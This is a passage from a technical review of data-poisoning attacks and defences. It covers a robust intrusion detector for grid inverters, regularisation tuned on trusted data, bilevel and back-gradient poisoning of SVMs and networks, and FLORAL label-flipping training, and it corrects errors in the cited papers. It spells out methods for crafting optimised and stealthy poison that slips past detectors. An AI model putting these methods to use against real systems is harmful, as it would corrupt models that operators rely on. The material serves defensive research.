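which gives α = 1.125. The poisoned command contributes only the constant −0.5, and it would contribute the same if it were 50 instead of 5. The later commands of 1.0 and 1.9 now have residuals of 0.125 and 0.775, so any threshold in between separates them.

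The paper calls the inner problem strongly convex and concludes that its solution is unique. The problem is convex, but it isn't strongly convex in α and δ together, because an opposite change in the corrections can cancel the effect of a change in α on the squared term. The solution may not be unique either. With two commands, 0 and 2, and λ = 0.5, every α from 0.5 to 1.5 is equally good. Both commands are at least λ from the fit throughout that range, so moving α raises the loss from one by as much as it lowers the loss from the other. Uniqueness requires an extra condition, such as enough records within λ of the fit to determine all four coefficients. With 1,000 records, this will usually hold.

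### Setting λ and τ on the trusted set

The choice of λ matters. In the example, a very small λ gives the median, 1.0, and any λ above 3.2 gives the least-squares fit, 1.8. Earlier researchers set this penalty by hand, whereas ul Abdeen and colleagues choose it together with τ by how well the detector performs on the trusted set:

minimise L = Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(|rᵢ| − τ))) over λ and τ,
where the residuals use the α that solves the inner problem for λ.

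The label yᵢ is +1 for a false command and −1 for an honest one. The logistic loss is small when residuals are well above τ for false commands and well below it for honest ones. The outer problem has two variables, and the inner one has four coefficients plus a correction for each record, which suits the sizes of the two datasets.

The gradient with respect to λ requires dα/dλ, the response of the fitted coefficients. Implicit differentiation is awkward in the original inner problem because |δ| has a corner at zero, and the Huber form avoids this. Sort the training records into those with residuals smaller than λ in size (I₁), those with r ≤ −λ, whose commands lie far above the expected value (I₂), and those with r ≥ λ, whose commands lie far below it (I₃). The slope of the total Huber loss is zero at the solution:

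Σ over I₁ of rᵢxᵢ − λ (Σ over I₂ of xᵢ − Σ over I₃ of xᵢ) = 0.

A small change in λ leaves every record in its group, unless one lies exactly on a boundary. Differentiating with respect to λ therefore gives

A · dα/dλ − (Σ over I₂ of xᵢ − Σ over I₃ of xᵢ) = 0,

where A is the sum of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ over I₁. If A is invertible,

dα/dλ = A⁻¹ (Σ over I₂ of xᵢ − Σ over I₃ of xᵢ).

In the example, A = 4 and only the poisoned record, which is in I₂, lies outside the band, so dα/dλ = 1/4. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the fit from 1.125 to 1.15, which matches this derivative.

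The theorem in the paper has an extra factor λ on the right-hand side, which would give 1/8 here. Since λ is positive, the error changes the length of each step in λ but not its direction, and a different step size could compensate for it. *Defense against joint poisoning and evasion attacks*, which ul Abdeen, Al-Tawaha and colleagues presented at the AAAI-25 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Security, still has the extra factor and the same tables of results.

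With the response known, define sᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(yᵢ(|rᵢ| − τ))), which is close to 1 for a badly misclassified command and close to 0 for a safely classified one. The two gradients are

∂L/∂τ = Σ yᵢsᵢ,
∂L/∂λ = −Σ yᵢsᵢ · sign(rᵢ) · xᵢ · dα/dλ.

The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Solve the inner problem on the large dataset with the current λ.
2. Compute the residuals and both gradients on the trusted set.
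3. Move λ and τ a short way against their gradients.

Suppose the trusted set contains the two later commands from the example, with λ = 0.5 and τ = 0.45. Both have s ≈ 0.42. The gradient for τ is zero because the threshold lies halfway between the two residuals, and the gradient for λ is about 0.21. A step of size 1 reduces λ to 0.29 and moves the fit to 1.07, so the residuals become 0.07 for the honest command and 0.83 for the false one, which are further apart than before.

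Both versions of the paper define sign(r) as 0 for negative residuals, where it should be −1. With that definition, the gradient for λ leaves out every trusted command above its expected value. In the example, this error halves the gradient. If the trusted set also contained a false command of 0.4, the error would reverse the gradient's direction. The paper's formula for the corrections works only with −1, so the error may be in the text but not in the code.

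A more serious weakness is that the outer loss depends on the units of measurement. Honest commands outnumber false ones four to one in the trusted set, so suppose the example had four honest commands of 1.0 for each false one of 1.9. Any threshold between 0.125 and 0.775 would classify them all correctly, but the threshold with the lowest loss is about 1.66, which would miss the false command. The logistic loss keeps falling as a correctly classified command moves away from the threshold, and at this scale the reduction in loss on four honest commands outweighs the increase on one false command. If the units were twenty times smaller, the best threshold would be equivalent to about 0.48 in the original units, which would classify every command correctly.

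The detectors in the experiments avoided the extreme case of never raising an alarm, perhaps because training stopped early. As future work, ul Abdeen and colleagues mention cost-sensitive learning, which could give the rarer false commands more weight.

### Results on a simulated grid

The experiments used the IEEE 13-bus feeder, a standard model of a small distribution network. Ul Abdeen and colleagues poisoned 10% or 30% of the large dataset by changing the recorded commands by 40%, 70% or 100% and adding a little noise. They produced the false commands in the same way. The baseline was the 2021 method, which uses least squares on the large dataset. They tuned its threshold on the trusted set to make the comparison fair.

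The table shows the average accuracy over 10 runs in per cent, with the new method first and the baseline second.

| Records poisoned | Size of poisoning | 40% false commands | 70% false commands | 100% false commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 86.4 / 85.3 | 93.8 / 93.6 | 93.1 / 92.2 |
| 10% | 70% | 84.4 / 82.9 | 94.5 / 93.8 | 95.4 / 95.0 |
| 10% | 100% | 85.1 / 82.5 | 92.6 / 91.1 | 94.6 / 93.4 |
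| 30% | 40% | 82.8 / 81.5 | 94.1 / 91.8 | 94.0 / 93.7 |
| 30% | 70% | 82.6 / 75.3 | 95.0 / 87.5 | 92.0 / 89.2 |
| 30% | 100% | 83.6 / 71.1 | 93.4 / 76.9 | 92.9 / 83.5 |

With 10% of the records poisoned, every gap is smaller than the standard deviation of the new method's results, but all nine favour the new method, so it may have a small real advantage. With 30% poisoned, the gaps grow with the size of the poisoning and reach 12.5 and 16.5 points in the bottom row.

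A simple example explains much of this pattern. Suppose every honest command is 1, and both attacks raise commands. If 10% of the records contain 2 instead of 1, least squares fits 1.1. An honest command then has a residual of 0.1 and a false command of 1.4 has a residual of 0.3, so a threshold can still separate them. If 30% of the records contain 2, the fit is 1.3, and the residuals are 0.3 for the honest command and 0.1 for the false one, so any threshold that flags the false command also flags the honest one. Larger false commands are easier to catch even with this fit, and the baseline's accuracy rises from 71.1% to 83.5% along the bottom row.

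Under the Huber loss, poisoning 30% of the records moves the fit in this example by only 3/7 of λ, however large the poisoned commands are. The new method's accuracy accordingly changes little between 40% and 100% poisoning. Ul Abdeen and colleagues attribute a slight drop at 100% to a few undetected outliers that bias the fit. But any outlier beyond λ pulls on the fit equally, whatever its size, and most of the drops are within the variation between runs.

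Accuracy overstates how well both detectors perform. If a fifth of the test commands are false, as in the trusted set, a detector that never raises an alarm is right 80% of the time. The baseline's accuracy is below 80% in three settings, and the new method's is only a few points above 80% when false commands are off by 40%.

ul Abdeen and colleagues define precision as the share of alarms that were justified and recall as the share of false commands that triggered an alarm. For the new method with 40% false commands and the heaviest poisoning, they report a precision of 91.3% and a recall of 63.2%. Under these definitions, those figures and the reported accuracy would imply that 38% of the test commands were false, while the baseline's figures in the same setting would imply 26%. Both sets of figures fit much better if precision and recall are averages over the two classes, honest and false,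 and about 22% of the test commands were false. On that reading, the new detector caught only about 26% of the false commands, with almost no false alarms, while the baseline caught fewer than 10% and raised false alarms on roughly a tenth of the honest commands.

On the same reading, the new detector caught about two-thirds of the false commands that were off by 70%, a large improvement on the baseline, which caught less than a third. A threshold that is too high would also produce many misses and almost no false alarms, and the unweighted outer loss pushes the threshold up.

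### Robust regression or end-to-end tuning

The new method replaces the baseline's least squares with Huber regression and chooses λ by detection performance. The experiments change both at once, so they can't show how much each contributes. Testing Huber regression with a conventional, fixed λ and a tuned threshold would have separated the two effects. The arithmetic above suggests that robust regression accounts for most of the gain, since in that example any moderately small λ keeps the fit close to 1.

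The two-level method may also be unnecessary for a problem this small. A defender could try 50 values of λ and fit a Huber regression for each, which is quick with four coefficients. For each fit, a threshold can divide the 200 trusted residuals in at most 201 ways, and the defender could check them all. This search would directly maximise accuracy, or any other measure the operator cared about, and would avoid the problem with units. The gradient method also solves the inner problem once per step, so it saves little computation. Gradients become useful when there are many outer variables, such as a separate penalty for each of hundreds of inverters.

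An even simpler baseline would ignore the large dataset and train only on the trusted set of 160 honest commands. The model has only four coefficients, so if the records are representative, a least-squares fit would typically estimate the expected command with an error of about a sixth of the noise in a single command. Poisoned data could not affect the fit. Zhang and colleagues found with forecasters that training on the trusted set alone works best once that set is large enough, and 160 verified records may well be enough for four coefficients. The two-level method would be easier to justify with a smaller trusted set or a model that needs more data.

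It is also unclear how well the detector would perform on unfamiliar false commands. ul Abdeen and colleagues do not say whether the false commands in the trusted set were distorted by the same percentage as those in the test. If they were, the defender had examples of the attack used in the test, which a real operator may not have.

### Attacks designed against the detector

The experiments used fixed distortions, and an adaptive attacker could do better at both stages. After training, an attacker who knows α and τ can send the largest command that stays within the threshold. With the example's fit of 1.125 and τ = 0.45, every command from 0.675 to 1.575 passes, so the attacker can raise an honest command of 1.0 by more than half without triggering an alarm. Better training can centre this range on the honest value, but narrowing it requires a smaller threshold, which causes more false alarms.

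The inputs are the weak point during training. The corrections δ apply to commands, and the experiments altered only commands, but someone with access to the database could also alter the recorded demand. Huber regression limits each record's pull on the fit to λ times its input, so a record with a large input can still have a large effect. In a model without a constant, for example, the expected command is α times the demand. Suppose four honest records have a demand of 1 and commands of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a poisoned record has a demand of 10 and a command of 50. Least squares fits α = 4.85, and Huber regression with λ = 0.5 fits 4.98, which is slightly worse. The honest records have a combined pull of at most 2, while the poisoned one can pull with up to 5, so the fit stays close to the poisoned record and the honest records become the outliers.

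A range check would catch a demand ten times the normal level. But in this model, if 30% of the records are poisoned and agree with each other, a demand about 2.4 times that of the clean records is enough to dominate the fit.

Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, showed that something similar happens on real data. They solved the attacker's two-level problem to optimise both the inputs and the outputs of the injected points. On house prices, their attack multiplied the error of ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on the squared size of the weights) by 60. Huber regression's error was 3.28 times that of the undefended model, even with the best of the five threshold settings they tried. They explain that the poisoned points resembled the honest data, whereas robust statistical methods are designed to detect outliers. The house-price model also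 had 275 inputs, which probably gave the attacker far more freedom to alter the data than the four inputs of the inverter model.

Their own defence, TRIM, fits a model, keeps the records with the smallest residuals, refits on those, and repeats until the selection stops changing. It discards the other records instead of limiting their influence. In their tests with up to 20% poisoned data, TRIM's error stayed within 1% of the error of a model trained on clean data. But TRIM needs to know how many records are clean, and ul Abdeen and colleagues assume this number is unknown.

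*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* describes an attack that defeats TRIM as well. The attacker maximises a weighted difference between the damage to the model and the risk of detection. The risk is lowest for points about one standard deviation above or below the regression line for clean data, where a clean point could easily lie. The attack isn't tailored to any particular defence. Huber regression did poorly on three of the four datasets, at several levels of stealth. At the stealthiest setting, most of the defences produced a larger error than using no defence, because they removed clean points and kept poisoned ones.

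Such attacks do less damage per point, so they need more points. The same paper describes this as realistic for sensors and connected devices, because many come from the same few suppliers and share vulnerabilities. Inverters fit that description fairly well. The smallest poisoning in the grid experiments changed commands by 40%, which may be much easier to notice than a change within the normal noise.

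Their proposed defence, BayesClean, fits a regression that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, and discards points outside a band around the predicted values. Poison that conflicts with the honest data widens the band, so the method discards fewer honest points than a fixed quota would. BayesClean did better than most other defences when more than 20–30% of the data was poisoned, and it needs neither a trusted set nor an estimate of the share of poison. DUTI, which looks for the training points that most influence the error on trusted data, also did well on all but one of the datasets. This gives some support to ul Abdeen and colleagues' use of trusted data, although their trusted set can influence the fit only through λ.

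### Other detectors for both attacks

ul Abdeen and colleagues describe their work as the first framework for an intrusion detector that is robust to poisoning and evasion together. The two-level formulation may well be new, but other researchers had already studied the combination in power grids. *Robust Graph Autoencoder Based Detection of False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) presents a neural network that learns what normal grid measurements look like across space and time. Under heavy poisoning, and with unfamiliar attacks on grid layouts that were not in its training data, its detection rate fell by only 1.6–3.7%.

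A closer precedent is *Robust Anomaly based Attack Detection in Smart Grids under Data Poisoning Attacks* (Bhattacharjee, Islam and Abedzadeh, 2022), which studies a smart-meter detector for 200 houses. The detector tracks the ratio between the harmonic and arithmetic means of the houses' electricity consumption, which is fairly stable in normal conditions. It adds up how far the ratio has strayed outside an expected range over a sliding window of days, and raises an alarm when the total passes an upper or lower threshold. It learns these thresholds from past totals. An attacker who falsifies meter readings during training can push these thresholds further apart, so that later false readings go unnoticed.

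Learning such a threshold is a regression on a constant alone, as in the example with five commands. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared several losses and found that the Cauchy loss protected the thresholds better than the Huber, squared or absolute loss. A distant point's pull on the fit levels off at λ under the Huber loss, but falls back towards zero under the Cauchy loss as the point moves further away. With a scale of 0.5, the Cauchy loss fits 1.016 to the five commands, compared with 1.125 for Huber. But the Cauchy loss isn't convex, so a fit may stop at a local minimum, and the hypergradient would no longer come from a simple formula like the one above.

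In *Mitigating Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on CPS Anomaly Detection*, Abedzadeh and Bhattacharjee (2025) extended this work with proofs about which loss suits which strength of poisoning. They choose the loss by analysing how the errors are distributed, whereas ul Abdeen and colleagues choose λ from labelled attacks. They also point out that poisoning is rare, so a defender has to weigh protection against the effect on false alarms. In *On the Role of Re-Descending M-estimators in Resilient Anomaly Detection*, they note that some robust methods overcompensate and raise more false alarms when the training data are clean. The tables from ul Abdeen and colleagues begin at 10% poisoning, so they don't show whether their detector also raises more false alarms when trained on clean data, which is what most operators will have most of the time.

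## Regularisation chosen while the training data are under attack

In the grid detector, λ limited how much a single record could influence the fit. A defender could choose the strength of regularisation, a more common setting found in most models, in the same way as λ. Regularisation adds a penalty on large weights to the training loss to stop a model from fitting noise. Its strength is a hyperparameter, a setting fixed before training starts. In *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020) studied how much protection regularisation offers if the defender adjusts its strength on a trusted set and the attacker expects this. Their attacker optimises every poisoned point, whereas the attacks in the grid experiments were fixed distortions.

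### Optimised poison for support vector machines

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, worked out how to compute such points for the support vector machine (SVM). The optimality conditions of an SVM give each training point a multiplier and so sort the points into three groups:

- points well on the correct side of the boundary have a multiplier of zero and no influence;
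- points exactly on the margin have a multiplier between zero and a cap C;
- points inside the margin or on the wrong side have a multiplier of C.

If the attacker moves a poisoned point slightly and no point changes group, the points on the margin must stay there. This gives linear equations for how the boundary moves, much as grouping the residuals did for the grid detector. The attacker can use them to find which direction to move the poisoned point to raise the error on validation data.

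*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) sets out the full attack procedure. The attacker copies a point from the class under attack, flips its label, and moves it in small fixed steps in the direction that raises the validation error. After each step, the attacker updates the SVM from the previous solution and stops if the error has barely changed. A badly chosen starting point can drift into the group of points with no influence on the SVM, where the slope of the validation error is zero and the search stalls.

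A single poisoned image raised the error on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to between 15% and 20%, according to *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022). To use more poisoned points, the attacker usually improves them one at a time, cycling through them repeatedly and clipping each back into the allowed range, as Jagielski and colleagues describe.

### Back-gradient optimisation

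The exact calculation requires a model trained to its optimum and, in its simplest form, the inverse of the Hessian. Computing that inverse takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights, so the method is practical only for small models. In 2017, Muñoz-González and others introduced back-gradient optimisation, a form of unrolling that made it possible to attack small neural networks. *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) uses a closely related procedure. Let x be a feature of the poisoned point, G the training loss, A the attacker's objective and η the step size.

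1. Train for T steps, each of the form w ← w − η · ∂G/∂w.
2. Set v to ∂A/∂w at the final weights, and set h to zero.
3. Go back through the training steps from last to first. At each one, subtract η · (∂²G/∂x∂w) · v from h, then multiply v by 1 − η · ∂²G/∂w².

At the end, h is the estimated hypergradient. At each stage of training, v measures how much a small change to the weights would have affected the final result. The attacker can store the weights from every step or, as in the 2017 method, reconstruct them by running the updates backwards. One backward pass gives the derivatives for every feature of every poisoned point, which is useful when an attack adjusts 350 images of 784 pixels each (274,400 numbers) at once.

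An example with one weight shows what the attacker gains and what can go wrong. Two clean points, both at (1, 1), follow the rule y = wx with w = 1. The attacker adds a point at (3, −3). Ridge regression minimises half the sum of squared errors plus λw²/2, which gives

ŵ = −7/(11 + λ).

With λ = 0 the fit is −0.64, and its squared error against the true value of 1 is 2.68. If the attacker keeps the label at −3 and moves the point to x = 2.23, the error rises to 2.80. A point closer to the origin has less influence on the fit, but fitting the same label there requires a steeper downward slope.

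The exact hypergradient at x = 3 is −0.24, so the attacker should reduce x. When training starts from w = 0 with η = 0.05, the estimated hypergradient is +0.34 after two steps and about zero after four, and it approaches −0.24 only after more steps. An attacker who stopped at two steps would therefore increase x, which is the wrong direction unless the victim also trained for only two steps. In that case, the estimate would be exactly right.

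### An attacker who expects the penalty to change

Earlier work on attacks treated λ as fixed. In 2015 Xiao and colleagues found that linear classifiers remained very vulnerable to optimised poison even with regularisation, but they used the same λ however much poison they added. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks…with the Right Hyperparameters*, call this conclusion too pessimistic because a defender with trusted data can change λ. They use the three-level problem described earlier, in which the defender chooses the strength of the penalty.

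The validation set V is now the trusted set, and the attacker also knows V. Ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data for testing, could not replace V because the held-back parts would also contain poison. In each round, the algorithm trains the model for T steps and runs a backward pass to compute the derivatives for λ and the poison. It then updates the poison to raise the loss on V and λ to lower it.

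In the ridge example, raising λ from 0 to 11 reduces the squared error from 2.68 to 1.74. As λ grows further, the error tends to 1, the error of a model that always predicts zero. Regularisation limits the damage but cannot recover the correct weight, because the poison has changed the weight's sign and regularisation only shrinks it towards zero. On clean data alone, the fitted weight would be 2/(2 + λ), so the defender would have chosen λ = 0 and had no protection.

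Increasing λ can undo poison that inflates the fitted weight. A poisoned point at (1, 3) raises the weight to 5/3 at λ = 0, and setting λ = 2 brings it back to exactly 1. A point at (3, 2.4) instead lowers the weight to 0.84, and any increase in λ lowers it further. An attacker who expects the defender to adjust λ will therefore avoid inflating the weight.

Classifiers may gain more from regularisation because only the sign of the prediction matters. Take four clean points with features (1, 0) and label +1, and one poisoned point with features (1, 1) and label −1. A least-squares classifier without a penalty has weights of 1 and −2, so a genuine input at (1, 0.6) scores −0.2 and gets the wrong label. With λ = 1, the weights are 7/11 and −9/11, and the same input scores about +0.15, which gives the correct label. The large second weight depended on the poisoned point alone, and the penalty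 shrank it more than the first.

The formulation also does not make fully clear who moves first. As written, the defender commits to λ and the attacker replies, but a defender who retunes on the trusted set moves after the attacker. In the earlier example with w = a/(1 + λ) and a between 0.5 and 2, a defender who commits first has a worst-case loss of 0.18. A defender who moves second loses at most 0.125, because the attacker does best with a = 0.5 and the defender answers with λ = 0. The algorithm updates λ and the attack together and at best finds a local saddle point, where neither side can gain by making a small change alone.

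### Fixed and retuned penalties compared

The 2020 experiments used small datasets, and the 2023 experiments extended them to more data and heavier poisoning. Every task had two classes.

| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 512 | 5,000 |
| Trusted images | 171 | 500, or 1,000 for CIFAR-10 |
| Largest share of poison | 16.6% | 35% |
| Digits (MNIST) | 0 or 8 | 0 or 8 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | T-shirt or pullover | trouser or pullover |
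| Photographs | dog or fish (ImageNet) | airplane or frog (CIFAR-10) |
| Weights in the neural networks | 266,433 | 25,393 or 198,785 |
| Penalty on the weights | squared size | squared or absolute size |

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested logistic regression and networks with two hidden layers. They compared a retuned penalty with three fixed settings: no penalty (or, in 2020, a tiny one), a very large penalty, and, for logistic regression, the value that cross-validation selected on clean data. They optimised a new attack for each case and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. For the networks, they drew new starting weights each time they updated the poison, so that the attack would not depend on one set of starting weights.

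With no penalty, or with the penalty chosen on clean data, the test error rose steeply as the poison increased. With the very large penalty, the error rose much less, but the model was noticeably worse on clean data, especially on CIFAR-10. The retuned penalty did about as well as the best alternative when there was no attack, and came close to the large penalty under heavy poisoning. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues report that in the 2020 test of a network on ImageNet, the error reached 12% at 16.6% poison with a tiny penalty, but stopped rising at about 10% poison with a retuned penalty.

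In the logistic regression experiments of 2023, the chosen penalty grew with the share of poison and then levelled off. Penalising the absolute size of the weights worked about as well as penalising their squared size. In the networks, a separate penalty for each layer gave almost the same error as a single one. The penalties on the later layers grew faster at first, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues suggest that these layers are more vulnerable. The evidence is indirect because the layers also differ greatly in their number of weights.

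A larger trusted set did not always help the defender, because the attacker used it too. When the defender retuned the penalty, a smaller trusted set gave a lower test error on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but a higher one on CIFAR-10. These results depend on the attacker knowing the trusted set exactly. A defender who kept it secret might well benefit from more data.

Like the grid experiments, the 2023 experiments do not include a model trained only on the trusted set, although its 500 verified images may be enough to tell a 0 from an 8. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say they aimed to show that a standard technique reduces the damage, not to design a specialised defence. The practical advice in the 2021 paper is only that organisations that train on untrusted data should readjust their hyperparameters regularly.

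The attack is also harder to optimise when λ changes at the same time, so some of the apparent protection may come from weaker attacks. Because gradient methods find only local solutions to these problems, the measured error is a lower bound on the error the best attacker could cause.

### A heuristic that rivals the bilevel attack

In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) question whether poisoning a linear classifier requires bilevel optimisation. Their method, BetaPoisoning, puts mislabelled points where the class under attack is densest, so that no straight boundary can separate the classes. It estimates the density from a separate sample and needs neither the victim's training data nor any retraining. To save more time, it builds each poisoned image as a weighted mixture of a few real images and adjusts only the weights. About 15 weights were enough for MNIST,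 instead of 784 pixel values, and 30 for CIFAR-10, instead of 3,072.

The comparison used 400 MNIST training images, more than the 2012 experiments, so each image was a smaller share of the data. BetaPoisoning reduced accuracy about as much as the bilevel attacks, and sometimes more when the victim's regularisation was weak. The table gives the time in seconds to produce enough poison to make up 20% of the training data, with the stronger of the two regularisation settings.

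| Victim | Task | Bilevel attack | BetaPoisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | digits 4 and 0 | 123 | 11 |
| Logistic regression | digits 4 and 0 | 261 | 11 |
| SVM | frog and ship | 116 | 7 |
| Logistic regression | frog and ship | 16,851 | 9 |

These results make the bilevel attack hard to justify for an attacker with a linear target, but a defender still has some reason to use it. BetaPoisoning does not take the victim's regularisation penalty into account, so a defender cannot use it to learn how an attacker would exploit the way the defender chooses λ. Cinà and colleagues also kept the regularisation fixed during each attack, although they too found that stronger regularisation made the classifiers more robust.

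The true optimum of the attacker's problem is by definition at least as harmful as any heuristic attack, when measured by the loss and data used in that problem. If a heuristic sometimes does more damage in tests, the bilevel attack may have stopped at a poor local solution. Part of the difference could also come from measuring accuracy on new data instead of loss on the validation set. A defender should also test a retuned penalty against heuristic attacks that need little computation, and judge it by the worst result.

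### Poison that also avoids detection

A second objection is that real attackers do not only maximise damage. The attack in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, which also defeats TRIM, weighs damage against the risk of detection. It calculates this risk as the product of the poisoned points' mean squared errors from two lines, one a standard deviation (σ) above the clean regression line and the other the same distance below it. For a single poisoned point at a signed distance r from the clean line, the product is proportional to (r² − σ²)², which is zero at r = σ and r = −σ. For a batch, it is zero only if all the points lie on the same one of the two lines.

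Points like these can still do damage. If they make up 30% of the data, spread evenly along the line and all one standard deviation above it, the fitted line moves up by 0.3σ and the mean squared error rises by 9%. Concentrating them at one end would tilt the line as well. Damage and detection risk can differ greatly in size, so the attack rescales both. In a small example without rescaling, the risk term dominated, and the poison switched from obvious outliers to points near the line at the first nonzero weight tried for detection.

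The defences may have done poorly against this attack partly because of how they were tested. The filters that need a quota discarded 40% of the data at every poisoning rate, which probably explains some of the harm when there was little poison. But in a separate illustration, TRIM was given the exact number of poisoned points and still began to miss some when about 24% of the data were poisoned.

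These results provide little evidence about how well a retuned penalty would work. Cross-validation on clean data had selected a penalty so small that it made almost no difference, and the experiments then used λ = 0. The same four researchers had earlier criticised this way of choosing λ. The ridge example suggests that retuning would help only against stealthy poison that inflates the weights, and an attacker who expected retuning could choose points just below the line instead.

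### Choosing the penalty by a certified bound

An attack gives only a lower bound on how bad the worst case is. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, calculate an upper bound and choose hyperparameters that make it small. In their setting, a model updates its weights after every new example. Each example has probability ε of coming from an attacker who has seen the current weights, as could happen when a company keeps tuning a model on user feedback.

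The bound works with any bounded function H of the weights. Let B be the largest value, over all possible weights w and all allowed poison, of

loss(w) + (expected H after the next update) − H(w).

At every step, then, the loss is at most B + H(w) − (expected H after the update). Over a long run, all the H terms cancel except the first and last, so the average loss cannot exceed B. This bound holds even if H is chosen poorly, though it may then be loose. Bose and colleagues search for H among quadratic functions. For linear classifiers, this search becomes a convex problem once they relax some of its terms.

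They then choose the hyperparameters that minimise

(loss on clean data) + κ · (certified bound),

where κ sets the importance of robustness. In the example with w = a/(1 + λ), the worst case is easy to calculate exactly and can stand in for the bound. With κ = 1 this rule selects λ = 0.25, where the clean loss is 0.02 and the worst-case loss is 0.18. With κ = 0.1 it selects λ = 1/6, where they are 0.01 and 0.26. The defender makes this choice before any poison arrives.

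Bose and colleagues average this rule over related tasks, because a learner cannot evaluate it on data it has not yet seen. For example, they used four other pairs of digits to prepare a classifier for the digits 1 and 7. They tried five learning rates and five penalty strengths, with 1% to 5% poison, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They then attacked the chosen models with flipped labels and with two gradient-based methods that had access to the current weights. The loss always stayed below the certified bound. In a further test, on a linear model that scores chatbot answers for qualities such as helpfulness, poorly chosen hyperparameters led to higher bounds and more damage from attacks.

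Another experiment, on estimating an average, is harder to interpret. The defence adds random noise to each update, and Bose and colleagues report that this defence did much better than none. But independent, zero-mean noise increases this estimator's squared error. Every term that involves the noise in the published objective is zero or positive, so minimising the objective should select no noise.

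The certificates for classifiers cover only linear models, and Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work. The guarantee also holds only if the share and size of the poison stay within assumed limits. Retuning on a trusted set works with neural networks and does not require setting these limits in advance, but it offers no guarantee. Bose and colleagues did not compare the two approaches on the same data.

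## FLORAL: a support vector machine trained on flipped labels

Regularisation makes a model less sensitive to individual training points, while adversarial training prepares it for particular attacks. The defender generates these attacks during training and fits the model to the attacked data. Researchers developed adversarial training mainly against evasion. *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) applies it to label flipping, a poisoning attack that changes labels but not inputs.

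Labels are often easy to tamper with because many organisations collect them from outside annotators. A filter for strange inputs will not detect a flipped label, and a few flips can do a lot of harm. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) cites an attack in which a single flip reduced the accuracy of a network that classifies the nodes of a graph by more than 17%.

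FLORAL (Flipping Labels for Adversarial Learning), a method from Bal and colleagues, trains an SVM in rounds. In each round, a simulated attacker flips some of the labels that most influence the current model, and then a small update moves the model towards fitting the altered data.

### Dual variables

An SVM minimises half the squared size of its weights plus C times the total hinge loss. For a point with label y (+1 or −1) and score s, the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − ys). The same problem has an equivalent form, the dual, with one variable αᵢ for each training point:

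minimise ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σᵢ αᵢ over α,
subject to Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0 and 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C.

K is the kernel, a measure of similarity between two inputs. Bal and colleagues use the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which allows curved boundaries. The trained model scores a new input x by Σᵢ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) plus a constant, so each training point moves the score toward its own label by αᵢ times its similarity to x. The dual variables αᵢ are the multipliers that Biggio and colleagues used to steer poisoned points. They range from zero for points with no influence to C for points inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary.

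Suppose four points lie on a line at −2, −1, 1 and 2. The first two have the label −1 and the others +1. With C = 10 and the product of two positions as the kernel, the solution is α = (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). The two inner points alone determine the boundary, which lies at zero.

### One round of training

FLORAL puts the model in the outer problem and the attacker in the inner one:

minimise ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢαⱼỹᵢỹⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) − Σᵢ αᵢ over α,
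subject to Σᵢ αᵢỹᵢ = 0 and 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C,
where ỹ is the training labels with the k points of largest αᵢ flipped.

The algorithm adds some randomness to the attacker's choice. Each round has four steps:

1. Rank the training points by their current αᵢ.
2. Flip the labels of k points chosen at random from the top B. The experiments used B = 2k.
3. Compute the gradient, whose entry for point i is ỹᵢ Σⱼ αⱼỹⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) − 1, and move α a short way against it.
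4. Project the result, which means replacing it with the nearest α that satisfies the constraints under the new labels.

Flips do not accumulate, because every round starts again from the labels in the training set. Bal and colleagues randomly choose the labels to flip from a larger group of candidates, to reduce the risk of settling in a poor local solution.

In the example, let B = 2 and k = 1. The two inner points rank highest. Suppose the attacker flips the one at 1. The votes of the inner points now cancel, so every entry of the gradient is −1, and a step of size 0.1 raises α to (0.1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.1). The constraint requires the values for the three points now labelled −1 to sum to the value for the point labelled +1. The projection therefore lowers the three values and raises the fourth by the same amount, about 0.37, stopping at zero for any value that would become negative. The result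 is about (0, 0.23, 0.23, 0.47). The point at 2, which had no influence before, now has the most, and the model relies less on the flipped point.

If the data already contain flipped labels, the same rule can correct some of them. A mislabelled point that the model fails to fit has αᵢ = C, the highest possible value, so it ranks at the top. Flipping its label restores the correct one.

### Different goals for the attacker and the model

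Adversarial training is usually a zero-sum game, in which the attacker maximises the same loss that the model minimises. Bal and colleagues reject this design, drawing on an argument that Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) made about evasion attacks in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*.

The defender and the attacker both care about classification error, but it is 0 or 1 for each input, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent cannot optimise it. Training therefore uses a smooth upper bound on the error as its loss. The defender lowers the error by minimising this loss, but an attacker can maximise it without raising the error.

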